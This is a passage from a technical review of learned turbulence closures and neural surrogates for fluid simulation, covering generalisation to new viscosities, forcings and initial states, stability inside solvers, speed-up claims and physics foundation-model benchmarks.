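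To find out why all three stopped at the same error, Agdestein and Sanderse estimated the best possible prediction directly, without training a network. They sorted the data into bins with similar gradient patterns and fitted the seven tensor-basis coefficients in each bin by least squares. This approximates the conditional mean, the average stress over all the flow states that share a gradient pattern. The error was 0.442 with one bin for all the data and 0.439 with 65,536 bins.

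The remaining error of about 0.44 therefore comes from the input. Many arrangements of small eddies produce the same filtered gradient at a point but different stresses, so a network that receives only that gradient cannot determine which stress is correct. Imposing symmetry or adding more weights or data cannot remove this uncertainty. Adding inputs from neighbouring points might, but Agdestein and Sanderse left that for future work.

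Averaging also affects how the closures exchange energy with the flow. Unresolved eddies usually drain energy from resolved ones, but in places they return it, a process called backscatter. This backscatter occurred at 22% of points in the filtered data but at only about 10% in the closures' predictions. The closures' median energy drain was 1.3 to 1.4 times the true value.

### Supplying the filter-scale Reynolds number

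None of these closures receives the viscosity. Agdestein and Sanderse trained a second version of each with one more input, the logarithm of the *filter-scale Reynolds number*

$$Re_\Delta = \frac{\Delta^2\,\|\nabla\overline{\mathbf{u}}\|}{\nu},$$

where $\|\nabla\overline{\mathbf{u}}\|$ is the root-mean-square gradient over the whole box. This is the local Reynolds number from the rescaling argument, with the filter width in place of the cell width. In the range of the $k^{-5/3}$ spectrum, the gradient at scale $\Delta$ is about $\varepsilon^{1/3}\Delta^{-2/3}$, so

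$$Re_\Delta \sim \frac{\varepsilon^{1/3}\Delta^{4/3}}{\nu} = \left(\frac{\Delta}{\eta}\right)^{4/3}.$$

It therefore measures how much larger the filter width is than the size $\eta$ of the smallest eddies. Like the ordinary Reynolds number, it does not change under the scaling symmetry.

A new input is useful only if the model can learn its effect from the training data. Agdestein and Sanderse point out that an earlier closure received a similar quantity but was trained at a single viscosity, so the input varied only with the filter width and the local gradient. Agdestein and Sanderse trained their closure at three viscosities and three filter widths, then tested it at a viscosity a third below the lowest in training and at filter widths between and beyond the training values.

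The relative stress error hardly depended on $Re_\Delta$, and adding the extra input barely changed it. At the new viscosity, the tensor-basis closure's error fell from 0.486 to 0.482. The input had a much larger effect on the energy drain. Without it, the closures removed too much energy at low $Re_\Delta$ and too little at high $Re_\Delta$. With it, the two equivariant closures stayed much closer to the correct drain, although the tensor-basis one overshot by about 50% at the highest $Re_\Delta$. The closures with the extra input also had the lowest errors in simulations at the highest Reynolds numbers.

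A single number could correct the drain because the typical pattern of the stress hardly changes with viscosity. Its strength does change, depending on how much energy lies below the filter. The evidence covers only a moderate range, with the Reynolds number based on the large eddies rising about fourfold from the highest training viscosity to the test viscosity.

They then applied the same closures to an unforced, decaying Taylor–Green vortex at one of the training viscosities. The table gives the median energy drain divided by its true value, first without and then with $Re_\Delta$ as an input. Filter widths are in units of the LES grid spacing.

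| Flow and filter width | Cube-equivariant network | Tensor-basis network |
|---|---|---|
| Forced turbulence, 2.5 | 1.38 → 1.28 | 1.34 → 1.27 |
| Taylor–Green, 2.5 | 2.07 → 1.80 | 1.99 → 1.78 |
| Taylor–Green, 5.0 | 1.38 → 1.61 | 1.37 → 1.59 |

Adding $Re_\Delta$ as an input reduced the excess at the narrow filter but increased it at the wide one. A decaying flow has less energy below the filter than a steadily forced flow at the same $Re_\Delta$, so $Re_\Delta$ alone is not enough to distinguish them. Even at the narrow filter, the input made the simulations slightly less accurate, and the relative error of the tensor-basis version rose from 0.49 to 0.52. Supplying $Re_\Delta$ therefore corrects well for a change of viscosity within one kind of flow, but is unreliable when the kind of flow also changes.

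### Why an accurate closure can destabilise a solver

An offline test gives a closure the exact filtered flow and compares its output with the true stress or that stress's effect on the flow. An online test runs the closure inside a solver. The two tests can rank closures very differently. In Agdestein and Sanderse's offline test, the dynamic Smagorinsky model, a conventional closure that adjusts its own strength, had a stress error of 96%. Online, it still reduced the simulation's error from 0.43 to 0.39, because it removed energy at a reasonable rate.

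The opposite also happens. *Stable a posteriori LES of 2D turbulence using convolutional neural networks* (Guan, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2021) trained the same ten-layer network on increasing amounts of data from decaying turbulence at $Re = 32{,}000$. The table shows both the network's offline correlation with the true closure term and what happened in simulations from five random starting fields.

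| Training snapshots | Correlation, all points | Correlation, backscatter points | Simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.78 | 0.63 | Blew up |
| 1,000 | 0.83 | 0.76 | Blew up |
| 10,000 | 0.90 | 0.89 | Noisy and unrealistic in some cases |
| 30,000 | 0.92 | 0.91 | Stable and accurate |
| 50,000 | 0.93 | 0.92 | Stable and accurate |

A smaller network with a correlation of 0.86 also blew up, while the dynamic Smagorinsky model, at 0.55, ran stably. No single correlation threshold would have separated the stable closures from the unstable ones.

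Backscatter, the return of energy to the resolved flow, helps to explain this. If a closure acts like an extra viscosity $\nu_e$, the amplitude of a wave changes as $e^{-(\nu+\nu_e)k^2t}$. Backscatter makes $\nu_e$ negative. If $|\nu_e|$ exceeds the real viscosity $\nu$, the wave grows, and the shortest waves on the grid grow fastest. In an offline test, mistaken backscatter adds a small error that does not carry over, because the next input is exact. In a simulation, it creates fine structure that the network receives as input at the next step.

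Guan and colleagues trace the instability to the networks' lower accuracy on backscatter when training data are scarce. The two correlations in the table rise together, so these numbers alone do not prove it. More direct evidence is that simulations with the smaller network stopped blowing up when they set its output to zero wherever it predicted backscatter. This change made the simulation lose energy even faster than with the dynamic Smagorinsky model.

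Numerical error is another cause. A coarse solver produces fields that contain its own discretisation errors, whereas offline training uses filtered fields from a much finer simulation. The training target also omits these errors, so the coarse solver would not stay accurate even if the model predicted the target perfectly. Training inside the solver, as Kochkov and colleagues did, addresses both problems, but differentiating a long chain of solver steps takes a lot of computing, and most industrial codes do not support it.

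### Closures learned from nudged simulations

Suriyanarayanan, Chakraborty and Maulik avoid differentiating the solver in *Deep Learning of Solver-Aware Turbulence Closures from Nudged LES Dynamics*, published in April 2026. They run a coarse simulation $\mathbf{v}$ alongside a DNS and add the force

$$\mathbf{f}_{\text{nudge}} = \mu\,(\mathbf{u}_{\text{obs}} - \mathbf{v}),$$

where $\mathbf{u}_{\text{obs}}$ is the DNS velocity at the coarse grid points and $\mu$ sets the strength of the pull. The force keeps the coarse flow close to the true one, so it has to make up for both the missing eddies and the solver's numerical errors. A network learns to predict it from $\mathbf{v}$ and replaces it in later runs, when no DNS is available. Its training inputs are states of the coarse solver itself.

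In three-dimensional turbulence, the average energy in the resulting simulations was within 1% of the true value, compared with 8% for the standard Smagorinsky closure and 4% for the dynamic one. But the network also learns to offset a particular solver's errors. In two dimensions, Suriyanarayanan and colleagues moved a network trained with strongly damping numerical schemes to a scheme that adds no damping, and the energy rose to about a hundred times its correct level. A hybrid model can therefore also fail when the numerical scheme changes after training. Retraining about 2% of the network's parameters on an eighth of the original amount of data fixed the problem in this case.

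They also applied a three-dimensional closure at a higher Reynolds number than it was trained on. For turbulence in a box, researchers often use $Re_\lambda$, which is based on an intermediate eddy size and grows roughly as the square root of $Re$. They trained the closure at $Re_\lambda \approx 36$ and applied it at $Re_\lambda \approx 113$, so $Re$ was about ten times higher. The forcing and the time step also changed.

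Without retraining on the new flow, the closure remained stable for about five turnover times and followed the total energy closely. Its correction had the right spatial structure but was too weak near the grid scale, so the smallest resolved eddies held too little energy. Fine-tuning the closure on nudged simulations of the new flow restored most of the missing energy. The dynamic Smagorinsky model blew up early in the same test.

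This result is encouraging, but the grid made the test easier, as it had for Kochkov and colleagues. The DNS spacing was 1.16 times $\eta$ in the old flow and about 1.2 times in the new one. The coarse grid was four times coarser in both, so its spacing was 4.6 and 4.8 times $\eta$, and by the formula above $Re_\Delta$ changed by only about 5%. The zero-shot closure still fell short, possibly because the flow has no clear range of universal eddies at $Re_\lambda \approx 36$.

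### Alternating between surrogate and solver

Duraisamy proposes a hybrid that runs a surrogate for $K$ steps, a full solver for $M$ steps, and then the surrogate again. The solver regenerates the fine eddies that the surrogate blurred, through the same cascade that produces them in a real flow. Errors build up for only $K$ steps before the solver takes over.

The solver makes the turbulence realistic again, but the flow can still differ from the true one. If the surrogate has put a large eddy in the wrong place, the solver continues correctly from that wrong state. Dai and colleagues found that one solver step hardly shrinks a typical surrogate error. Resets should therefore help long-run statistics more than forecasts of individual eddies. Weather services face the same problem and correct their forecasts with new observations, which provide information about the true state that a solver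 cannot.

If one surrogate step takes time $C_N$ and one solver step of the same length takes $C_F$, the speed-up over the solver alone is

$$\frac{(K+M)\,C_F}{K\,C_N + M\,C_F} \;<\; \frac{K+M}{M}.$$

With nine surrogate steps for each solver step, the speed-up stays below tenfold however fast the surrogate is. Duraisamy expects accuracy to limit $K$ before computing time does, because a surrogate with strong spectral bias needs frequent resets even if its one-step error is small.

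At a new setting, alternating between surrogate and solver steps trades accuracy directly against computation. If the force on the single mode doubles but the surrogate still applies its old constants, surrogate steps pull the amplitude toward 1 and solver steps pull it equally strongly toward 2. With nine surrogate steps for every solver step, the average settles at 1.1, so the model recovers a tenth of the missing response for a tenth of the solver's work. Alternation can limit the drift of a surrogate that is nearly right, but it is a poor way to correct for a new force.

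Duraisamy leaves open whether to switch at fixed intervals or when a warning sign appears, such as a growing equation residual, and whether the solver could restore only the fine scales. He also describes an ice-sheet model in which a network and a conventional solver handle different equations. The network calculates the ice velocity, which takes the most computation, while the solver updates the ice thickness and conserves mass. Because the solver steps the model forward in time, the network's errors are less likely to build up.

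### How much faster these models are

Kochkov and colleagues' hybrid solver gains its 80-fold speed-up by using a coarser grid and longer time steps. Making the grid ten times coarser in two directions and the time steps ten times longer cuts the work by a factor of 1000. On the same grid, the hybrid took about 12 times as long per step as the conventional solver, so the net speed-up is $1000/12 \approx 80$. The hybrid performed 150 times as many arithmetic operations, but Google's TPU chip executes a network's matrix multiplications very efficiently. The speed-up would be lower on hardware less suited to them.

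The figure also depends on the conventional solver used for comparison, a finite-volume solver chosen because it can handle walls and irregular shapes. In the periodic boxes tested, a spectral solver, which represents the flow as waves, can usually reach the same accuracy on a much coarser grid and would have been a stronger baseline.

Such choices have distorted much of the literature. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) examined 76 articles claiming that machine learning outperforms a standard numerical method at solving fluid-related equations. Of these, 60 (79%) used a weak baseline, meaning the comparison put the numerical method at a disadvantage. They also found widespread signs that researchers leave negative results unpublished.

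More recent comparisons give smaller and more variable speed-ups. *Solver-as-Teacher* (2026) times solvers and pure surrogates on the same graphics processor. For two-dimensional Kolmogorov flow, the solver was 2.8 times faster than the surrogate. In three dimensions, the two were equally fast on a 64 × 64 × 64 grid, and the surrogate was 3.0 times faster on a 96 × 96 × 96 grid. For some simpler equations, the solver was up to 36 times faster. Surrogates give the largest speed-ups when the solver needs many small steps, or a slow iterative calculation, to produce one frame.

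*TurtLES* (2026) reports that surrogates of a large three-dimensional turbulent wake cut processor time by a factor of about 3 to 16, and describes these savings as modest compared with those common for smaller problems. Running the surrogate on faster hardware than the solver can inflate such figures. In *Hybrid Neural World Models* (2026), a surrogate for two-dimensional gas flow was 26 times faster than the solver when both ran on the same ordinary processor, and 186 times faster when only the surrogate moved to a graphics processor.

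Replacing one component of a solver can save at most the time that component takes to run. If it takes 40% of the running time, even an instant replacement makes the whole simulation only $1/0.6 \approx 1.7$ times faster. *When a neural surrogate cannot accelerate a solver* (2026) measured the total running time of a production code at equal fidelity and found no speed-up.

A learned closure is often more useful for improving accuracy than for saving time. Agdestein and Sanderse's DNS took about 9,800 seconds and their large-eddy simulations took between 11 and 169, mostly because of the coarser grid. The coarse run took 11 seconds with no closure, 34 with the dynamic Smagorinsky model, and 43 with the 3,000-weight tensor-basis closure that receives $Re_\Delta$. The learned closure took about 25% longer than the conventional one and reduced the simulation's error from 0.39 to 0.35.

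None of these timings includes the time needed to generate training data. Kochkov and colleagues' network needed no new simulations for $Re = 4000$, but Subel and colleagues needed a long DNS at the new forcing to retrain their closure.

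## Training across many settings and adapting to a new one

A hybrid model receives a new viscosity or force through its solver. A network without a solver has to learn how the flow depends on these quantities from training data in which they vary, and it then needs information about the new setting. Researchers can supply the setting as an input, let the network infer it from past frames or solved examples, or train the network further on a little data from the new flow.

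| Route | What it needs at the new setting |
|---|---|
| Setting as an input | The values of the viscosity, force and boundary conditions |
| Inference from past frames | A few consecutive frames of the new flow |
| Inference from solved examples | A few pairs of coarse and fine solutions |
| Fine-tuning | Some simulations or measurements, and more training |

Past frames can be enough to recover a system's parameters. With $r = f = 1$ and a start at $u = 0$, the first three values of the single Fourier mode are 0, 0.09516 and 0.18127. The second change is 0.905 times the first. This ratio equals $e^{-0.1r}$, so $r = 1$, and the first change then gives $f = 1$. If the mode has already settled, the three values are equal and determine only $f/r$. Turbulence never settles to a constant value, so its frames remain informative, but a coarse grid may leave out the small eddies that depend most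 on viscosity.

### Inside and outside the training range

Suppose a network has to predict the mode's long-run amplitude, which is $1/r$ when $f = 1$. It trains at $r = 1$ and $r = 2$ and fits a straight line through the two results, as a small ReLU network might. Its largest error between these values is 12.5%, at $r = 1.5$. At $r = 0.25$ it predicts 1.375 instead of 4, which is 66% too low. Adding training data at $r = 1.25$, 1.5 and 1.75 cuts the largest error inside the range to 1.25%, but the error at $r = 0.25$ is still 60% if the network extends the line between $r = 1$ and $r = 1.25$.

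Denser training data therefore turn extrapolation into interpolation only between the lowest and highest training values. The climate emulator that Clark and colleagues trained on independently varied ocean temperatures and CO₂ levels passed tests within both ranges. Closures that receive the filter-scale Reynolds number have the same limit. Because of the scaling symmetry, the relevant range is that of the Reynolds number and other dimensionless quantities, not of speed or viscosity alone.

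The number of combinations to cover grows quickly with the number of parameters. With five values of each, two parameters make 25 combinations and five make 3,125. Describing the shape of a wall can take many more than five parameters.

### Reacting flows with few training conditions

Training data for engineering problems often cover few conditions. For the REALM benchmark, Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking neural surrogates on realistic spatiotemporal multiphysics flows*, assembled 11 datasets of flows with chemical reactions, including jet flames, detonations, rocket combustors and building fires. Each simulation typically took hundreds to thousands of processor hours, so each dataset contains only 6 to 36 simulations. The dataset for a rocket combustor with seven injectors has six, one for each combination of two fuel mixtures and three levels of thrust. REALM reserves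 whole simulations for testing, so in most of the datasets the networks are tested on a combination of conditions that was absent from training.

Mao and colleagues trained more than a dozen kinds of network with the same procedure, which included short rollouts. On regular two-dimensional grids, the best ones preserved the flow's main structures over long forecasts. In the seven-injector rocket flame, most networks reached a relative error of almost 100% within a few steps. Accuracy depended more on a network's design than on its number of weights. A variant of the Fourier neural operator that treats each direction separately did best on regular grids. DeepONet, which computes each point's value from its coordinates, did poorly there but had the lowest errors on irregular meshes.

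Some of the failures did not show up in correlation scores. A detonation leaves a pattern of cells where shock waves collide, and engineers use the size of these cells to assess how the detonation behaves. In a two-dimensional detonation, several networks' predictions correlated above 0.8 with the true fields but did not reproduce how the average cell size changed over time.

New operating conditions may explain only part of these errors. The chemistry in these flows is at least a hundred million times faster than the fluid motion, which would make the flows hard to predict even under familiar conditions. In several datasets, the networks did better on training simulations than on test simulations, which Mao and colleagues attribute to overfitting. With six or nine simulations, overfitting is hard to distinguish from a failure to generalise to new conditions.

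### DyAd: inferring the setting from past frames

Wang, Walters and Yu (2021), in *Meta-Learning Dynamics Forecasting Using Task Inference*, built DyAd, an early network that infers the setting of a turbulent flow. An encoder applies convolutions across space and time to 20 past frames, averages the result and outputs a vector $z$ that should describe the setting. A forecaster then predicts the next state from the same frames and $z$.

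The encoder trains first, with a loss that penalises errors in predicting a known property of the flow, such as its mean vorticity. Because the setting stays the same throughout a simulation, the loss also penalises differences between the vectors $z$ from different times in the same simulation. A last term keeps $z$ from shrinking toward zero, which would trivially reduce these differences.

In the forecaster, $z$ rescales and shifts each internal channel $x_i$:

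$$x_i \;\mapsto\; \sigma_i(z)\,\frac{x_i-\mathrm{mean}(x_i)}{\mathrm{std}(x_i)} + \mu_i(z).$$

Wang and colleagues chose this form because coefficients such as viscosity multiply terms in the equations, while forces enter as added terms. Another layer uses $z$ to compute the padding around the grid, so the model can treat the boundary differently from one flow to another without changing its weights.

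The turbulence test used simulations of buoyant flows on a 64 × 64 grid with 25 buoyancy strengths, from 1 to 25. The models were trained on 80% of the strengths and tested on the rest. The table gives root-mean-square errors over 20 predicted steps. MAML, a method that prepares a network for quick fine-tuning, received extra data from the new flows.

| Model | Familiar buoyancy, later times | New buoyancy |
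|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 0.94 | 0.65 |
| U-Net | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| MAML, fine-tuned | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| DyAd without its encoder | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| DyAd with random encoder labels | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| DyAd | 0.42 | 0.51 |

Most of DyAd's advantage at new buoyancies came from the encoder. The forecaster also responded to the setting the encoder inferred. Its forecast became more turbulent when Wang and colleagues kept its input frames fixed but showed the encoder a flow with stronger buoyancy. Wang and Yu credit DyAd with using physical knowledge to distinguish systems. Much of that knowledge is in the choice of mean vorticity as the label, and the table includes results with random labels for comparison.

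The test covers interpolation better than extrapolation. The two held-out buoyancy strengths that the paper illustrates, 9 and 21, lie well inside the range from 1 to 25. The ordinary networks even had lower errors at new buoyancies than at later times for buoyancies they had trained on.

Wang and colleagues also derived an upper bound on the error. The bound is the sum of the encoder's error, the forecaster's error, a measure of the distance between the new flow's data and the training data, and some smaller terms. A more accurate encoder reduces the first term but not the distance between a flow with a buoyancy of 50 and the training flows.

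DyAd's advantage was smaller on real ocean currents, whose forces are not fully known. In new regions, its velocity error was 7.04, compared with 7.10 for the next-best method and 7.61 for a U-Net.

### Learning a correction from solved examples

*In-Context Learning for Multi-Fidelity Multiscale Model Closure* (Li, Zahr and colleagues, October 2026) uses solved examples instead of past frames. Its transformer receives up to five pairs of coarse and fine solutions from the new setting, then another coarse solution, and predicts the matching fine solution. Its weights stay fixed, as when a language model learns a task from examples in its prompt. The network corrects a finished coarse solution without feeding the correction back into the solver, so the method avoids the instabilities of closures that run inside the solver.

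The main tests use one-dimensional equations of the form

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} = q_2\frac{\partial^2 u}{\partial x^2} - q_1\frac{\partial F(u)}{\partial x},$$

with four choices of $F$, each with and without viscosity. The network, with only about 255,000 weights, trained on 560 such equations with $q_1$ between 0.5 and 2.0. The table gives relative $L^2$ errors for equations absent from training.

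| Range of $q_1$ | Coarse solution | Network's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 2.00, as in training | 39.3% | 3.7% |
| 0.45 to 0.50 | 45.5% | 5.0% |
| 2.00 to 2.20 | 32.0% | 3.8% |

The network did use the examples. When Li, Zahr and colleagues replaced them with examples from another equation of the same type, its error rose from 3.7% to 11.5%.

However, the tests outside the training range go only 10% beyond each end. A change of variable makes them look narrower still. With $\tau = q_1t$, the equation becomes

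$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial \tau} = \frac{q_2}{q_1}\,\frac{\partial^2 u}{\partial x^2} - \frac{\partial F(u)}{\partial x},$$

so only the ratio $q_2/q_1$, which acts as the inverse of a Reynolds number, and the final value of $\tau$ matter. In training, $q_2$ lay between 0.005 and 0.02 in the viscous equations, so the ratio covered 0.0025 to 0.04, a sixteenfold range. Nearly all the supposedly out-of-range viscous cases fall inside it, and the most extreme possible values are about 0.0023 and 0.044. The final $\tau$ goes from a training range of 1 to 4 to at most 4.4 and at least 0.9. Shi's test on two-dimensional flow, by comparison, lowered the viscosity tenfold.

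A second test used the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation. The coefficient $\beta$ of its damping term was between 0.070 and 0.085 in training and up to 0.100 in the test. The network's error rose only from 4.4% to 4.6%, but stronger damping also reduced the coarse solution's error from 29.2% to 17.7%. The network therefore removed about 85% of the coarse error inside the training range and 74% outside it.

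The examples in this test came from other times in the same simulation and interval as the question, so the network could receive fine solutions from both before and after the time it had to predict. In a stricter test at values of $\beta$ seen in training, the examples ended at $t = 3.0$ and the questions extended to $t = 3.25$, and the error was 6.6%. Training on later times from other values of $\beta$ lowered the error to 5.1%, so data from some values of $\beta$ partly made up for missing data at others.

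The study covers one-dimensional equations and ice sheets, not turbulence. For turbulence, each example would need a simulation that resolves far smaller eddies than the coarse simulation does. Running a few of these could save computation if an engineer needed hundreds of predictions at the new setting, but not if they needed only one.

### Pretrained models and PhysBiasBench

Large pretrained models, or physics foundation models, extend the training range to many physical systems. In *Towards a Physics Foundation Model*, Wiesner, Gray and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer called GPhyT on 1.8 terabytes of simulations, including flows around obstacles, shock waves and heated convection. GPhyT receives four past frames and no equations. The researchers varied the time between frames and scaled each dataset separately so that the network would have to infer time and length scales from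 the frames.

On new simulations of the training systems, GPhyT's next-frame predictions had a median squared error one-seventh that of the next-best multi-physics model, or about 2.6 times smaller before squaring. A plain U-Net also beat two of the three specialised models in the comparison. *PhysiX* (2025), a model with 4.5 billion weights, outperformed earlier single-task models on the eight simulation tasks it was trained on.

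Wiesner and colleagues claim only that GPhyT's predictions are physically plausible for boundary conditions and physical systems absent from training. This is a weak standard because a surrogate can produce a flow that looks realistic but belongs to a different setting. They also emphasise that none of the models they tested could replace a numerical solver.

*Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, May 2026) introduced a broader test called PhysBiasBench. It compared five architectures (DPOT, GPhyT, MORPH, MPP and Poseidon) on eight equations, including Kolmogorov flow and decaying two-dimensional turbulence. Each architecture started from random weights or from one of three pretrained versions of different sizes, then trained on the benchmark's data. The networks received five frames and predicted the next ten.

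The 25 test regimes combine five levels of complexity in the starting state with five levels of "dynamic scale", Chu and colleagues' term for the time gap between frames. The viscosity and Reynolds number stay fixed for each equation. Chu and colleagues trained on every second, third or fourth frame of a simulation, and tested on these spacings as well as on every frame and every fifth frame. The table gives averages over all models and equations, for training data divided evenly among three regimes. The ratio compares each model's error with its own error in the training regimes.

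| Test regimes | Relative error | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 0.225 | 1.00 |
| New combinations of familiar levels | 0.282 | 2.57 |
| Complexity outside the training range | 0.287 | 2.55 |
| Time gap outside the training range | 0.428 | 4.75 |
| Both outside | 0.419 | 4.75 |

In the hardest regimes, the ratio reached seven to eight. As in Shikhman's stress test, the ratio can be large just because the original error was tiny. When the time gap changed, the average error only about doubled, and the median ratio was 1.9.

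For the wave equation, errors rose about ninefold at both new time gaps, even the shorter one, where the field changes less from frame to frame. Five input frames contain enough information to estimate how fast the waves move, but the networks evidently did not use it well. Weighting the training data toward complex regimes instead of simple ones lowered the average error at new time gaps only from 0.436 to 0.424. Both tested gaps were still outside the training range.

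PhysBiasBench does change one setting, the forcing wavenumber, which serves as its complexity axis for Kolmogorov flow. Training used wavenumbers 3, 4 and 5, and the tests outside that range used 2 and 6. In those tests, the error stayed close to its training level in many regimes and sometimes fell, especially at wavenumber 2, the simpler case. This is only mild evidence that a model can handle a forcing just outside its training range, because forcing at larger scales may also have made the flow easier to predict.

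Pretraining did not help consistently. Among models of the same size, it increased the error in 15 of the 40 pairs of architecture and equation. Larger pretrained models were worse than the smallest one in 25.0% of comparisons, although the largest was the best of the three sizes in 23 of the 40 pairs. On decaying turbulence, pretraining lowered Poseidon's error by 38% and GPhyT's by 20%. On the Fisher–KPP equation, which models spreading populations and was an easy case for most of the networks, it roughly tripled Poseidon's error. The benchmark also provides 600 training simulations per equation, which reduces the need for pretraining.

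### Fine-tuning on a few simulations

Fine-tuning fits a network to data from the new setting, but usually only one setting at a time. If we double the force and retrain the network that stored two constants for the single mode, it learns $u\mapsto 0.9048u + 0.1903$, which correctly settles at 2 but also settles at 2 for every other force, including the original one. In turbulence, the choice of layers to retrain also matters, as Subel and colleagues found for closures.

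Pretraining could reduce how much new data this takes. *Emergent Transfer of a Physics Foundation Model from Simulation to Laboratory Turbulence* (Mukhopadhyay, Nixon and colleagues, June 2026) tested this with Walrus, a model pretrained on a broad set of simulations. The test flow was the Rayleigh–Taylor instability, in which a heavy fluid sinks in fingers into a lighter one below it and the two mix turbulently. Walrus had not trained on this flow, and without fine-tuning it failed to reproduce the flow's structure or any of the standard measurements.

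After fine-tuning on three direct numerical simulations, the model reproduced the shape of the rising bubbles, the energy spectrum and the growth of the mixing layer in a simulation kept for testing. Fine-tuning on just one simulation was enough to give an excellent spectrum. Standard networks such as the Fourier neural operator and the U-Net failed on the same task.

The more surprising result concerns laboratory experiments. The thickness $h$ of the mixing layer eventually grows as

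$$h \sim \alpha A g t^2,$$

where $g$ is gravity and $A$ is the density difference divided by the sum of the densities. Most experiments give $\alpha$ of about 0.06 to 0.07, while idealised simulations give 0.02 to 0.03, and researchers have debated the reason for decades. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues fine-tuned Walrus on two-dimensional slices of idealised simulations and then gave it the first few frames of an experiment. Its late-time growth rate came close to 0.07, although it had never trained on experimental data. The early growth did not match, because the experiment starts with the removal of a barrier that the simulations lack.

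Mukhopadhyay and colleagues conclude that initial conditions play a crucial role in the discrepancy. The result supports this because the experimental frames contain large-scale disturbances that the idealised simulations lack. A model that overestimated mixing could also produce 0.07. This is less likely because the version fine-tuned on three-dimensional simulations gave the correct value of about 0.02 from simulated initial conditions, but the laboratory test used a different version.

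Walrus also handled a flow with a stable density gradient, which resists mixing and eventually stops it. Although trained only on flows without such a gradient, the fine-tuned model correctly predicted that the mixing layer would slow and stay confined. The agreement was only qualitative, but it is impressive because Amarel and colleagues' networks transferred so little between different starting states. However, the gradient is part of the density field, so it was present in the input frames, and the equations for how density drives the flow stayed the same. By the classification used for the other surrogates, this is mainly a new initial state. A new viscosity or external force would not appear in the first frame in the same way, so the model would have to infer it from how the flow moves.
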